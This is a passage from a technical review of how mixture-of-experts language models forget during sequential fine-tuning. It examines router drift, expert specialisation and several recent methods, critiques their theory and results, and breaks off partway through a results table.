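| Experts | Router training | CIFAR-100 (%) | Tiny ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 17.1 | 17.4 |
| 8 | stops early | 25.5 | 37.6 |
| 8 | continues | 10.3 | 10.5 |
| 10 | stops early | 32.9 | 28.3 |
| 10 | continues | 9.1 | 10.3 |

In all four comparisons, stopping the router's training at least doubled accuracy, and models that kept training the router did worse than a single network. This is good evidence that stopping matters with these losses. The effect of the number of experts is much less clear, since ten experts did better than eight on one collection and worse on the other.

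Each round's images seem to come from a single class, so an expert could do well by always naming that class. The single network scored very close to the 16.7%, or about one in six, that it would get by always naming the class it had trained on last. The experiment may therefore mostly test whether the router finds an expert with the right label, rather than whether experts retain anything complicated.

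### From recurring regressions to a language model

Fine-tuning a language model differs from this setting in several ways, and the most damaging for the theory is probably that each task comes only once. The router needs about $M/\eta$ rounds of randomly mixed tasks before it specialises. With eight experts and $\eta = 0.5$, that is about 16 rounds, which is longer than a 15-task sequence if each task counts as one round.

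Counting every batch as a round doesn't help, because consecutive batches come from the same task. Suppose task A fills the first few hundred rounds. Each time an expert receives A, its score on A falls and the others' scores rise, so the router sends A to another expert, and soon all of them have been trained on A. When task B arrives, training on it overwrites what was learned from A in whichever experts receive B. If router training continues, B is also routed to one expert after another and may overwrite A in all of them. If router training stopped before B arrived, A's inputs would still be spread over all the experts, including the ones B has changed. Load balancing helps assign tasks to separate experts when they arrive in random order, but when they arrive one at a time it spreads the first task over every expert.

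*Scalable Continual Learning* (Candocia, Inan and colleagues, 2025) makes the related criticism that MoE models in general can't adapt to completely new tasks as the number of tasks grows. It proposes adding experts when new tasks arrive, which worked in simulations. A new expert would avoid the problem with task B, provided the router sends B to it and keeps A away.

The theory also assumes that conflicting tasks can be identified from their inputs. Every task has its own signal, and in the clustered case, tasks with similar signals have similar targets. But interference in a layer is worst when two tasks have similar inputs and need different outputs. A router that receives only the inputs has little basis for separating such tasks. The locality loss can't supply the missing information, because it can only lower an expert's score on inputs that look the same for both tasks.

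The router here makes one decision for a whole round, whereas language models route each token separately. An expert in a language model can therefore specialise in, say, punctuation or verb endings and serve every task. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* criticises earlier theory of this kind for studying isolated MoE layers without attention, and for defining tasks as clusters of data that don't resemble language. It proves that a one-layer transformer can route each kind of fact to its own expert. However, the proof constructs suitable weights by hand and doesn't show that training would find them.

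Early stopping is also harder to apply in a deep network. In the linear model, the router takes the raw data as input, so freezing its weights fixes its decisions, apart from the noise. In a language model, the router takes features computed by earlier layers, so further training of those layers can change the routing even if the router's weights are frozen. The linear model has no shared layers, so it also leaves out the forgetting they can cause.

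The argument for stopping router training may not apply to language models, because it depends on losses that only lower the chosen expert's score. Ordinary MoE models have no locality loss, and the prediction loss can raise the score of an expert that does well. Thérien et al. (2025), in *Continual Pre-Training of MoEs*, found that MoE language models with standard balancing methods were surprisingly robust to changes in the training data, even without replay. That result comes from pre-training on 600 billion tokens per model, so it may not carry over to fine-tuning on a few thousand examples. Router drift can still reduce accuracy. In *SAME* (2026), later changes to the router alone lowered accuracy on the first task by up to 2.1%, with that task's experts and features frozen.

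The locality loss might be worth trying in a language model, since it needs no old data and its inputs take little compute. It would need changes, because one batch updates many experts at once and Adam's step sizes are a poor measure of how badly a task fits an expert. The router would probably also need a loss that rewards good choices, so that it could keep training without eventually sending tasks to the wrong experts.

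## Whether trained routers separate tasks and stay stable

Assumption A1 in the ProCL proof requires different tasks to use different programs, and the bounds for MoE layers require a similar separation of tasks across experts. Trained routers often meet this condition when two tasks look very different, such as code and biomedical text. Tasks in the same language and format tend to share most of their experts. The separation can also change later, because training on new tasks keeps updating the router.

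### Nine subjects, mostly the same experts

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, tested three open MoE language models on MMLU, grouping its 57 subjects into nine domains, such as physics, or business and law. For each domain, they averaged the routing weights in each layer over all the questions and listed the experts with the highest averages, taking as many as the model uses per token. They measured the overlap between two domains' lists by dividing the number of experts in both lists by the number in at least one.

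They also computed the Gini coefficient of the routing weights, which is 0 if all experts get equal weight and close to 1 if a few get nearly all of it.

| | OLMoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| experts per layer | 64 | 64 | 128 |
| experts used per token | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| average overlap between domains | 0.874 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.896 | 0.921 | 0.947 |
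| Gini if the same experts always shared the weight equally | 0.875 | 0.906 | 0.938 |

An overlap of 0.87 means two domains share about 7.5 of OLMoE's top eight experts, whereas two random lists would share one on average. If the eight experts had equal weights, the cosine between the two domains' gate vectors would be about 0.93, where 1 means no separation.

If a layer always used the same $k$ of its $E$ experts equally, its Gini coefficient would be $1 - k/E$, which gives the bottom row of the table. This formula accounts for nearly all of the difference between the models' coefficients. Wang and colleagues instead take Qwen3's higher coefficient as a sign that a larger pool of experts concentrates the routing further.

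In every layer they also identified a "standing committee" of experts that consistently rank near the top in more than 80% of domains. Committees had one to five members and received up to 70.5% of the routing weight. Common words like "the" and "in" and question words like "which" repeatedly activated committee members, while technical terms were spread over many experts.

These numbers probably overstate how much the domains share, because by default Wang and colleagues recorded the routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts usually end with the same few words whatever the subject, so the router may have received nearly the same input each time. Developers also normally train such models to spread tokens across the experts, so the same eight are unlikely to dominate at every position in a text.

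A second test ran DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 web texts in ten languages. Small committees appeared again, with 12% to 66% of the routing weight, but their members were mostly different. In the 14 layers with published results, the web-text committees had 28 members, and only eight of these were also in the MMLU committee for the same layer, compared with about one expected by chance. The definition of a committee is strict, so an expert can drop out while still receiving a lot of weight, but the result suggests that the committees depend on the kind of text.

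Committee experts affect the model's performance. Wang and colleagues suppressed the committee in one layer at a time, and in the three layers they highlight, the share of correct MMLU answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%. They did not test suppressing random experts for comparison. Among the questions the model still answered, it got only 5% to 19% right, below the 25% expected from guessing. The suppression seems to have disrupted answering in general, so the result is weak evidence about what knowledge those experts encode.

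### Where experts do specialise

In the clearest contrary result, Chowdhury and colleagues found a 5.6% overlap between the experts for code and those for biomedical text, which is close to what the routing bounds assume. Wang and colleagues themselves cite earlier studies of multilingual MoE models in which some experts mainly served particular languages. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* cites an analysis of Qwen 1.5-MoE that found experts for particular kinds of fact, such as countries and their capitals.

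These findings are compatible with the MMLU result if routers respond mainly to surface features of the text. Code and biomedical prose differ in vocabulary and grammar, as do two languages, whereas two MMLU subjects share a language, a question format and most of their common words. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* cites evidence that routing each token separately tends to produce experts that specialise in surface features of syntax, while routing each text as a whole favours experts that specialise in subject matter.

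This pattern is unhelpful for sequential fine-tuning because tasks with similar inputs but different outputs interfere most, and a router of this kind is least likely to separate them.

### Ordinary training does not reward separation

In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues trained small one-layer models on synthetic sentences about facts from Wikidata. Each task was one relation between two entities, with five sentence templates and 200 pairs of entities. They compared three ways of training the model: the usual prediction loss, the same loss with a load-balancing penalty, and the prediction loss with a task-routing loss,

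$$L_{\text{router}} = -\frac1N\sum_{x=1}^{N}\log p_{x,e_x}$$

where $p_{x,e_x}$ is the router's probability for the expert assigned to token $x$'s task.

With 20 tasks and seven experts, the first two methods spread each task across experts, while the third sent each task mostly to one. Accuracy was similar for all three, and often slightly higher with the task-routing loss when there were many experts. Separating tasks therefore seems to have little effect on the prediction loss, at least in this simple setting. A designer can get separation without sacrificing much accuracy, but has to train for it explicitly and provide task labels. In sequential fine-tuning the labels are available, since each stage trains one task, but applying this loss to task B's inputs does nothing to keep task A's inputs on their experts.

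Load balancing is a poor substitute, as the numbers in *Routing in Gradient Space* show. Li and colleagues measured gradient-mass purity, the share of an expert's gradient that comes from its dominant task, with gradient size measured by length. They trained LoRA experts on mixtures of five to eight text-classification tasks, with eight experts per layer and four used per token. The results below average over two frozen language models:

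| Router training | Accuracy (%) | Purity | Variance of load |
|---|---|---|---|
| task loss only | 75.93 | 0.437 | 0.0312 |
| with load penalty | 75.56 | 0.443 | 0.0103 |
| with Switch-style balancing | 75.73 | 0.442 | 0.0085 |
| with gradient-aligned routing | 77.02 | 0.565 | 0.0154 |

The two balancing penalties reduced the variance of load by about 70%, but purity rose by less than 0.01 and accuracy fell slightly. The paper's own method, gradient-aligned routing, scores each expert by summing the gradients assigned to it, squaring the length of the sum, and dividing by the expert's load. The router is rewarded for high scores. Suppose three gradients have length 1, the first two have an inner product of 0.9, and the other two pairs have 0.2. Grouping the first two and leaving the third alone gives a total score of 2.9, while either other pairing gives 2.2.

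Purity can overstate how well a router separates tasks. If one task's gradient has length 3 in every expert and another's has length 1, purity is 0.75 even though both tasks use every expert equally. In a different setting, with experts in the classification head of the language model RoBERTa, a gradient-surgery method had higher purity than gradient-aligned routing but lower accuracy than plain training.

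The same classification-head experiments show a more direct failure of specialisation. When the router chose one expert per example and trained only on the task loss, it sent nearly every example to a single expert in 17 of 25 runs. With gradient-aligned routing, this happened once. However, all of these runs trained the tasks jointly. Gradient-aligned routing compares gradients from several tasks at once, and a model trained on one task at a time doesn't have those gradients.

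*SAME*, by Xie, Tang and colleagues, also provides some evidence from sequential training. They trained LoRA experts on eight image-and-text tasks in turn and measured the entropy of the routing weights in a middle layer. Without their method for freezing experts, entropy stayed between 90% and 96% of its maximum after every task. The average gates were therefore nearly uniform, so the overlap between tasks was close to complete. With freezing, entropy fell to 48% by the last task, but some of this concentration is imposed by the method, which switches off the frozen experts while a task trains.

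### The router's own contribution to forgetting

Suppose the experts did separate two tasks perfectly. Later training could still harm the earlier one, because both tasks share the router's parameters. Let $y = \sum_n a_n E_n$ be the layer's output on an old input, with gates $a_n$ and expert outputs $E_n$. If later training changes these to $a'_n$ and $E'_n$, the output changes by

$$y' - y = \sum_n (a'_n - a_n)\,E_n + \sum_n a'_n\,(E'_n - E_n)$$

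The first sum is the effect of router drift and the second is the effect of changes to the experts. Freezing the old experts removes the second sum only if the new gates also avoid every expert that has changed.

To first order, the loss of task A has a corresponding term for the router's parameters $\varphi$:

$$\Delta L_A \approx -\eta\,\langle g_A, g_B\rangle_{\text{experts}} - \eta\,\langle \nabla_\varphi L_A, \nabla_\varphi L_B\rangle$$

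The bounds for programs and experts cover the first product and have nothing to say about the second. For a router that gives expert $n$ the score $\varphi_n\cdot x$ and passes the scores through a softmax, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{\varphi_n} L = a_n\,\big[\delta\cdot(E_n - y)\big]\,x$$

where $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The bracket is positive if shifting weight to expert $n$ would raise the loss. Multiplying the gradients for one input from each task produces the factor $x_A \cdot x_B$, so routers interfere most when the two tasks' inputs look alike.

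The product also contains $a_{A,n}\,a_{B,n}$ for each expert, which makes it small when the router has separated the tasks. The tasks usually aren't separated when training on the new one starts. If the new task's inputs resemble the old task's, the router first sends them to the old task's experts, and the gates overlap while the router learns to send them elsewhere.

A small example shows what this can do. Take two experts and let $v = \varphi_1 - \varphi_2$, so that $v\cdot x$ is the first expert's lead in score. Task A has input $(1, 0)$, task B has input $(0.6, 0.8)$, and $v = (2, 0)$ after training on A. A's gates are then 0.88 and 0.12. Suppose B needs the second expert, and training changes $v$ along B's input until the first expert trails by 2 on B:

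$$v = (2, 0) - 3.2\times(0.6,\ 0.8) = (0.08,\ -2.56)$$

On task A, the first expert's lead is now only 0.08, so the gates are 0.52 and 0.48. If the first expert outputs 1 on A's input and the second outputs −1, the output on A has fallen from 0.76 to 0.04, although neither expert has changed.

The damage from router drift depends on how different the experts are. If the second expert had output 0.9 instead of −1, A's output would have fallen only from 0.99 to 0.95. Specialised experts therefore protect old tasks from overwriting but make a given amount of router drift more harmful.

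With top-$k$ routing, old inputs keep the same experts until an unselected expert's score overtakes a selected one's. The output then jumps, and no inner product predicts this jump in advance. In the example, this would happen with top-1 routing if training on B pushed the first expert's lead on B to −2.2 instead of −2. *Router Drift Control* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning, notes that router drift also changes which experts learn from each token.

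### How much damage drift does on its own

*SAME* contains an experiment that isolates the first sum. Xie and colleagues kept the experts and internal features from the end of the first task, ScienceQA, and replaced only the router with its version from each later stage:

| Router taken after task | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| overlap with original routing | 0.933 | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.931 | 0.934 | 0.912 | 0.927 |
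| drop in ScienceQA accuracy (%) | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

Router drift alone reduced accuracy every time, which is good evidence that the missing term is real. Most of the change in routing happened during the second task, and overlap then moved only from 0.933 to 0.927 by the end. The largest drop in accuracy came after task 7, when overlap was lowest, but the two rows are almost unrelated without that column. How much the routing changed seems to matter less than which inputs and experts the change affected.

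The drops are small compared with total forgetting. MoELoRA, a standard method with LoRA experts and no protection against drift, lost 11.9 points on ScienceQA over the full sequence. If the router experiment used the same kind of model, router drift directly caused roughly a tenth of that loss. An effect of about this size is expected with nearly uniform gates, since experts that all train on everything probably have similar outputs.

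Xie and colleagues also ran the opposite test, keeping the experts from each later stage and retraining only the router on ScienceQA. Accuracy didn't return to its original level, and the drops were worst after tasks 2 and 5, so the experts themselves had lost some of their ability on ScienceQA.

Some of their forgetting was only a change in capitalization. After the second task, whose answers are mostly lowercase, 70.6% of the ScienceQA answers with the right meaning were marked wrong because the model wrote "a" instead of "A". Accuracy recovered after the third task, where many answers begin with capitals, and fell again after another task with lowercase answers. This forgetting would be easy to mistake for a loss of scientific knowledge.

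#### Slowing the router's updates

SAME is designed to prevent both kinds of drift. It keeps a summary of the directions that router inputs have used, and splits each router update into a part along heavily used directions and a part along barely used ones. Updates along barely used directions are nearly harmless because old inputs have almost no component there. SAME multiplies the update along each heavily used direction by that direction's strength divided by an average that includes stronger directions.

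If the strengths are 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the average covers all directions up to the current one, the multipliers are 1, 0.67, 0.43 and 0.27. The strongest direction gets the full update, although old inputs may well use it most, so the formula doesn't guarantee stable routing. In practice, however, routing on first-task inputs drifted much less with this component than without it.

Average accuracy on the eight tasks rose from 50.6% for MoELoRA to 61.3% with the router component, 65.9% with expert protection added, and 66.8% with freezing added too. The first gain is hard to interpret. It includes 9.4 points on ScienceQA, far more than the 2.1% lost to router drift in the direct test. More stable routing could also help indirectly, by keeping new tasks from training the old tasks' experts. But the 50.6% matches a figure that *SAME* elsewhere takes from an earlier publication, so implementation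 differences may account for part of the gain. On a ten-task benchmark where Xie and colleagues reran every baseline themselves, the complete method beat MoELoRA by only 2.1 points (46.5% and 44.5%).

### When the router and the experts drift together

Hou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PASs-MoE*, argue that the two kinds of drift make each other worse. The router's preferences and the experts' abilities both change to suit the new task, but nothing keeps the changes consistent for old inputs. Their remedy removes the separate router. Each LoRA expert has a matrix $A_e$ that reduces the layer's input $h$ to $r$ numbers, and the size of that result sets the expert's gate:

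$$s_e = \frac1r\lVert A_e h\rVert^2, \qquad \pi_e = \text{softmax}(s)_e$$

An expert that responds strongly to an input therefore gets more weight. A second component penalizes changes to the rows of $A_e$ and columns of $B_e$ that earlier tasks used most.

This ties the gates to the experts but doesn't keep the gates fixed. If two experts each score 1 on an old input, each has a gate of 0.5. If training on a new task then doubles the first expert's $A_e$, its score on the old input rises to 4 and its gate to 0.95. The penalty is needed to limit such changes.

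Hou and colleagues trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model that takes images and text, on seven tasks in sequence, using six experts. They calculate BWT by dividing by all seven tasks, so the right-hand column shows it recalculated in the usual way, dividing by the six tasks before the last.

| Method | Final accuracy | BWT as printed | BWT over six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| one LoRA adapter | 28.24 | −22.09 | −25.8 |
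| six experts, top-$k$ | 32.38 | −15.34 | −16.4 |
| six experts, softmax over all | 43.36 | −6.64 | −7.7 |
| gates from $A_e$ | 46.31 | −4.24 | −4.9 |
| gates from $A_e$, with penalty | 48.46 | −2.15 | −2.5 |

The complete method forgot least. Its average includes a 10.4-point gain on questions about art. The other five earlier tasks lost 5.1 points on average, compared with 9.8 under ordinary softmax routing. Hou and colleagues also found that routing on old inputs drifted less under their method. This fits their explanation, although a common cause could have reduced both the drift and the forgetting. All these results come from a single random seed.

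Of the two ordinary routers, top-$k$ routing forgot about twice as much as softmax routing over all experts. This is more surprising, because top-$k$ routing gives unselected experts a gate of exactly zero, which should protect them. Its accuracy just after each task was also lower on all seven, so it did not forget more because it had learned more. One possible reason is the jump described above, since a small change in scores can replace one expert with another under top-$k$ routing but only slightly shifts the blend under softmax.

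### When new experts attract old inputs

Adding experts for new tasks and freezing the old ones prevents overwriting, but the router can still drift, and adding an expert can change the old gates. If two experts have scores of 2 and 0 on an old input, their gates are 0.88 and 0.12. Adding a third expert with a score of 2 on that input reduces those gates to 0.47 and 0.06, and the new expert's gate is 0.47.

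Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning*, observed this in an existing image classification method, where experts added later became active on images from earlier tasks. Their method, StaR-MoE, records the router's distribution over experts for each class, $\hat P_c$, when the model learns that class, along with the mean and variance of the router's inputs. During later tasks, it generates synthetic inputs from these statistics and penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\hat P_c$ to the current routing distribution. Every newer expert has probability zero in $\hat P_c$.

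Their Proposition 1 turns this penalty into a bound on drift. If the total penalty over $N$ old classes, averaged over layers with weights that sum to one, is at most $\xi$, then

$$\text{total drift} \le \sqrt{2N\xi}$$

where the drift for a class is the sum of the absolute changes in its routing probabilities. The proof rests on Pinsker's inequality, which says that this sum is at most $\sqrt{2D}$ when the divergence is $D$. Adding up the classes with Cauchy–Schwarz introduces the factor $\sqrt N$. If the penalty averages 0.005 per class, the drift averages at most 0.1 per class, which means that at most 5% of the routing weight has moved.

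This bound concerns the router itself, unlike the program-routing bound. But it applies to the synthetic inputs and to softmax weights over all experts, whereas the model runs on real inputs with top-$k$ routing. It also limits only the change in routing. The resulting change in the output depends on how much the experts differ.

StaR-MoE has a second penalty that discourages the new task from overloading a few experts, without forcing equal use of the old and new ones. On two image collections, each split into ten tasks, the average accuracy after the last task was:

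| Training | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|
| classification loss only | 75.20 | 57.87 |
| with overload penalty | 76.18 | 59.12 |
| with routing penalty | 78.62 | 59.71 |
| with both | 79.43 | 61.75 |

The routing penalty alone added 3.4 and 1.8 points to a design that trains only the newest expert and the router. These gains are modest, but together with the direct test in SAME, they are fairly strong evidence that router drift lowers scores by a few points in such systems.

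In *CP-MoE*, Liu, Nguyen and Salim (2026) keep a fixed pool of experts and try to choose suitable ones for each task before changing any of them. They first train a temporary LoRA expert on a small part of the task's data, with everything else frozen. They compare its internal representations with those of the permanent experts to find which permanent experts are compatible, and the router then favours those. While training the temporary expert, they also score how much each parameter contributed to learning the task, based on Zenke and colleagues' method. They use these scores to select which parameters of the permanent experts to protect, then discard the temporary expert.

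Liu and colleagues report better results than existing methods on sequences of language tasks and less forgetting on questions about images. They argue that load balancing is harmful in this setting because it can push a new task onto unsuitable experts to even out their use. This is plausible because specialised experts should be used unevenly during a long run of examples from one task. The approach still favours sharing experts between tasks with similar representations, even if those tasks need different outputs.

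Early stopping was the remedy in the linear model. For large MoE models, *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) recommends a temporary penalty on changes to the router's scores while the model moves from one task to the next. Freezing the router altogether would be simpler, but the paper advises against it on the grounds that a frozen router leaves the experts too little room to adapt.

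### Do MoE models forget less than dense ones?

The available comparisons don't settle this for whole language models. Thérien et al. compared MoE models with a dense model of matched compute during continued pre-training and found that the MoE models still learned more from the same amount of text. This is reassuring about the router, but it doesn't show that the MoE models forgot less.

For adapters, the evidence favours several experts over one. Hou and colleagues varied the number of experts with ordinary softmax routing:

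| Experts | Final accuracy | BWT as printed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.24 | −22.09 |
| 2 | 39.44 | −10.18 |
| 4 | 41.11 | −7.91 |
| 6 | 43.36 | −6.64 |
| 8 | 43.58 | −6.79 |

Most of the improvement came from going from one expert to two. Two experts can't give each of seven tasks its own parameters, so separation by task is unlikely to be the main reason. The improvement might come from separating tasks into two broad groups, or from differences in how a blend of adapters trains.

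*SAME* includes similar comparisons. On the ten-task benchmark, MoELoRA's final accuracy was 44.5%, compared with 37.2% for a single LoRA adapter and 39.1% for a single adapter that also replayed old examples. On another benchmark with six tasks, the corresponding figures were 52.1%, 37.9% and 61.2%, so replay helped more than adding experts on the shorter sequence. Final accuracy reflects both learning and retention, and only Hou and colleagues' comparison measures forgetting directly.

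## Routing each attention head separately

Routers may fail to separate tasks because their input mixes the outputs of several attention heads. In a transformer, the experts usually follow an attention layer. Each head in that layer gathers information from other positions in the text, and different heads tend to pick up different information. The layer combines their outputs into one vector per token, and the router uses that vector to choose experts.

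In *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that this combined input is the main reason MoE transformers forget. They say the router has to sort tokens by whole combinations of features, and many different combinations end up at the same expert. Their remedy, MH-MoE, cuts that input into slices and routes each slice separately. It reduced forgetting greatly in a small model but barely in a larger one, and the theory behind it has serious gaps.

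### What the router receives

Chen and colleagues studied the language model Qwen3-0.6B on Chinese social media posts and statements from the US central bank. They trained linear classifiers to predict four features from the router's input: the dataset, the text's stance, how common the token is, and its position. The classifiers did well above chance on all four, and those for different features relied on largely different directions. When they replaced one slice of the input vector with its average value, accuracy fell much more for some slices than for others, and the important slices differed between features.

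They call these slices heads, but a slice is not the output of one attention head. The standard layer joins the heads' outputs and multiplies them by an output matrix, as described in *Efficient Few-Shot Continual Learning in Vision-Language Models* (Panos, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025), so every entry of the result can depend on every head. In Qwen3-0.6B, the sizes differ too. Its 16 heads output 128 numbers each, or 2,048 in total, while its internal vectors have 1,024 entries, according to *Qwen3-0.6B*, a page in an online model catalogue.

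The experiment therefore suggests that features are spread unevenly across the router's input, but it doesn't show which heads they come from. Mixing the vector's entries at random before slicing it would test whether the choice of slices matters.

### Counting the combinations on a route

For tokens from the old task, let $p(c \mid r)$ be the share of those on route $r$ that have feature combination $c$. The effective composition number is

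$$N_{\text{eff}}(r) = \frac{1}{\sum_c p(c \mid r)^2}$$

With four possible combinations:

| Shares on the route | $N_{\text{eff}}$ |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.92 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 4 |

Chen and colleagues found $N_{\text{eff}}$ values well above 1 throughout the network. Training on a new task raised the loss on old tokens more on routes with a higher $N_{\text{eff}}$.

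This association is weak evidence that mixing causes forgetting, because $N_{\text{eff}}$ contains no information about the new task. The new task can't overwrite the expert on a route it never uses, however mixed the old tokens there are, but heavy use can completely overwrite an expert even where $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 1. Chen and colleagues grouped routes so that each group had about the same number of old tokens, but this doesn't equalise the number of new ones. Routes that receive many kinds of old token probably receive more new tokens too. A token's loss also depends on every layer, so part of the rise in loss on a route may come from changes elsewhere in the model.

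### The lemma and the theorem

Lemma 2.1 limits how much of a route a few combinations can cover. For any set $S$ of at most $m$ combinations,

$$\Pr[c \notin S] \;\ge\; 1 - \sqrt{\frac{m}{N_{\text{eff}}}}$$

The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the sum of the shares in $S$. For the middle row of the table and $m = 1$, the lemma guarantees that at least 28% of the tokens are outside $S$, close to the true minimum of 30%. For the bottom row, it guarantees at least 50%, while the true minimum is 75%.

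Theorem 2.2 uses this lemma to bound forgetting from below. Consider one update that moves the parameters a distance $\eta$. Every combination's loss has a gradient no longer than $G$, and $L$ limits how fast that gradient can change. $S$ contains the combinations that the update happens to suit. The theorem assumes that for every combination outside $S$, the loss rises by at least $\kappa$ with probability at least $\rho$. If $F_r$ is the average old-task loss on the route, its expected change is then supposed to satisfy

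$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta F_r] \;\ge\; (1-a)\big(\rho\kappa - (1-\rho)M\big)$$

$$a = \sqrt{m/N_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad M = \eta G + \tfrac{L\eta^2}{2}$$

where the factor $1-a$ counts as zero if it is negative. $M$ is the most that one update can change any combination's loss, in either direction.

This bound can be positive only if $\rho$ is above one half. The harm $\kappa$ can't exceed $M$, so $\rho\kappa > (1-\rho)M$ requires $\rho > 1-\rho$. Usually $\rho$ has to be much higher, because the exact condition is

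$$\rho > \frac{M}{M+\kappa}$$

If the harm is a tenth of the largest possible change, then $\rho$ must exceed 91%. The theorem therefore predicts forgetting only if we assume that a typical update harms most combinations most of the time, and it doesn't explain why that would be true.

#### A missing term

The proof also wrongly drops the combinations in $S$ from the average, as if their losses could not fall. The update suits these combinations, so their losses may well fall.

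Suppose a route has two combinations, with shares of 0.7 and 0.3, and both losses are linear. An update lowers the first loss by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1. Let $S$ contain the first, so that $m = 1$, $\rho = 1$ and $\kappa = M = 0.1$. $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 1.72, which makes the theorem's lower bound +0.024. But the average loss actually changes by

$$0.7\times(-0.1) + 0.3\times 0.1 = -0.04$$

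The theorem is therefore false as stated. Allowing for the largest possible improvement in $S$ repairs it:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta F_r] \;\ge\; (1-a)\big(\rho\kappa-(1-\rho)M\big) - aM$$

In the example, the corrected bound is −0.052, which is consistent with the actual change. The corrected bound can be positive only if $N_{\text{eff}} > 4m$, whereas the published bound requires only $N_{\text{eff}} > m$.

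$N_{\text{eff}}$ matters only because the repaired theorem assumes that an update leaves at most a few combinations unharmed. If each combination is equally likely to be harmed, and by the same amount, then mixing several on one route makes forgetting vary less from route to route but doesn't change its expected value.

### Near-zero cosines are not conflicts

Chen and colleagues support the theorem's assumption by comparing gradients. They scaled every token's gradient to length 1, averaged them for each feature combination, and computed cosines between the averages. Averages from two random halves of the same combination pointed in similar directions, while those from different combinations mostly had cosines near zero. They conclude that one update cannot suit many combinations, so combinations that share parameters will interfere.

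An update can fail to help a combination without harming it. To first order, orthogonal gradients don't interact. If the cosines are small and about equally often positive and negative, small updates should lower a combination's loss about as often as they raise it. That puts $\rho$ near one half, the point at which the theorem stops predicting forgetting. Consistent harm would have to come from curvature, the other term in the identity that *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* proves, or from conflicts that don't show up in the averages.

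Scaling every gradient to length 1 can hide a conflict completely. Suppose a combination has three tokens, with gradients $(10, 0)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. After scaling, the first two cancel and the average is $(0, 0.33)$. The actual average is $(3, 0.33)$. If another combination's gradient is $(-1, 0)$, the cosine with the scaled average is zero, but the actual inner product is −3. (In a model this size, a small negative cosine can also be a real conflict that is hard to distinguish from zero.)

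A direct test would take real updates from the new task and record how often and by how much each combination's old loss rose. Those measurements would give $\rho$ and $\kappa$.

### How MH-MoE works

MH-MoE replaces the single routing decision with one for each slice:

1. It cuts the token's vector $h$, which has $d$ entries, into $H$ slices $h_1, \dots, h_H$ of $d/H$ entries each.
2. Each slice goes to its own small router, which scores $K$ experts. These experts are private, so no other slice can use them.
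3. The router selects the $k$ experts with the highest scores and applies a softmax to those scores to get their gates.
4. Each selected expert turns its slice into a full output vector with $d$ entries.
5. The layer adds up all the outputs, multiplied by their gates:

$$y = \sum_{m=1}^{H}\sum_{j \in S_m} \alpha_{m,j}\,E^{(m)}_j(h_m)$$

Here $S_m$ is the set of experts selected for slice $m$, and $\alpha_{m,j}$ are the gates. There are $\binom{K}{k}^H$ possible routes. With $H = 8$ slices, $K = 4$ experts per slice and $k = 1$ selected, 32 experts give $4^8 = 65{,}536$ routes.

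The number of routes says little about separation, because training changes experts, and each expert lies on many routes. In this layer, every expert is on 16,384 of them. If routers chose at random, two tokens would share experts as follows:

| Layer | Possible routes | Selected experts in common | Chance of sharing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| one router, 1 of 4 experts | 4 | 25% | 75% |
| one router, 5 of 26 experts | 65,780 | 19% | 31% |
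| eight routers, each 1 of 4 experts | 65,536 | 25% | 10% |

The third layer has over 16,000 times as many routes as the first, but two tokens still share a quarter of their selected experts on average, and they are much less likely to share none. MH-MoE can therefore reduce sharing between tasks only if its routers respond to useful differences between the slices.

For the same reason, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is misleading when computed for each complete route. Suppose a layer has two slices with two experts each, and one slice's router sorts tokens by subject while the other's sorts them by stance. If there are two subjects and two stances, equally common and independent, each route receives one combination of subject and stance, so its $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 1. But each expert belongs to two routes and receives two combinations, so its $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 2. Chen and colleagues report that MH-MoE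 has a lower $N_{\text{eff}}$ per route than a standard MoE layer, but this doesn't establish that its experts receive less varied tokens.

#### Do the routers train at all?

When each router selects one expert, as in the main experiments, the published formula takes a softmax over a single score, which always gives 1. The gate therefore doesn't depend on the score, and the task loss provides no gradient for the router. Chen and colleagues describe no other loss for it. If their code follows the formula, each router keeps its random initialization and assigns slices to experts by a fixed rule.

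A fixed router can't drift through its own training, which could reduce forgetting for a reason unrelated to attention heads. The standard MoE baseline multiplies expert outputs by the router's probabilities, so its router may well train. Freezing that router would be a useful control. The code may compute the gates differently from the paper.

### Results on eight tasks

Chen and colleagues trained two models on TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks that includes stance detection, meeting summaries, Python code, science questions, arithmetic and simplified German news. Their main baseline, LoRAMoE, has LoRA experts and a single router per layer. EWC penalises changes to weights that seem important for old tasks. The first score in each pair is the average over all eight tasks, measured after training on the last one.

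| Method | Qwen3-0.6B, final score | BWT | Qwen3-8B, final score | BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sequential LoRA | 29.5 | −19.0 | 54.0 | −7.3 |
| EWC | 35.5 | −12.3 | 54.5 | −7.5 |
| GEM | 35.7 | −12.4 | 54.3 | −6.4 |
| O-LoRA | 43.4 | −8.1 | 56.7 | −5.4 |
| LoRAMoE | 37.8 | −11.2 | 55.1 | −5.5 |
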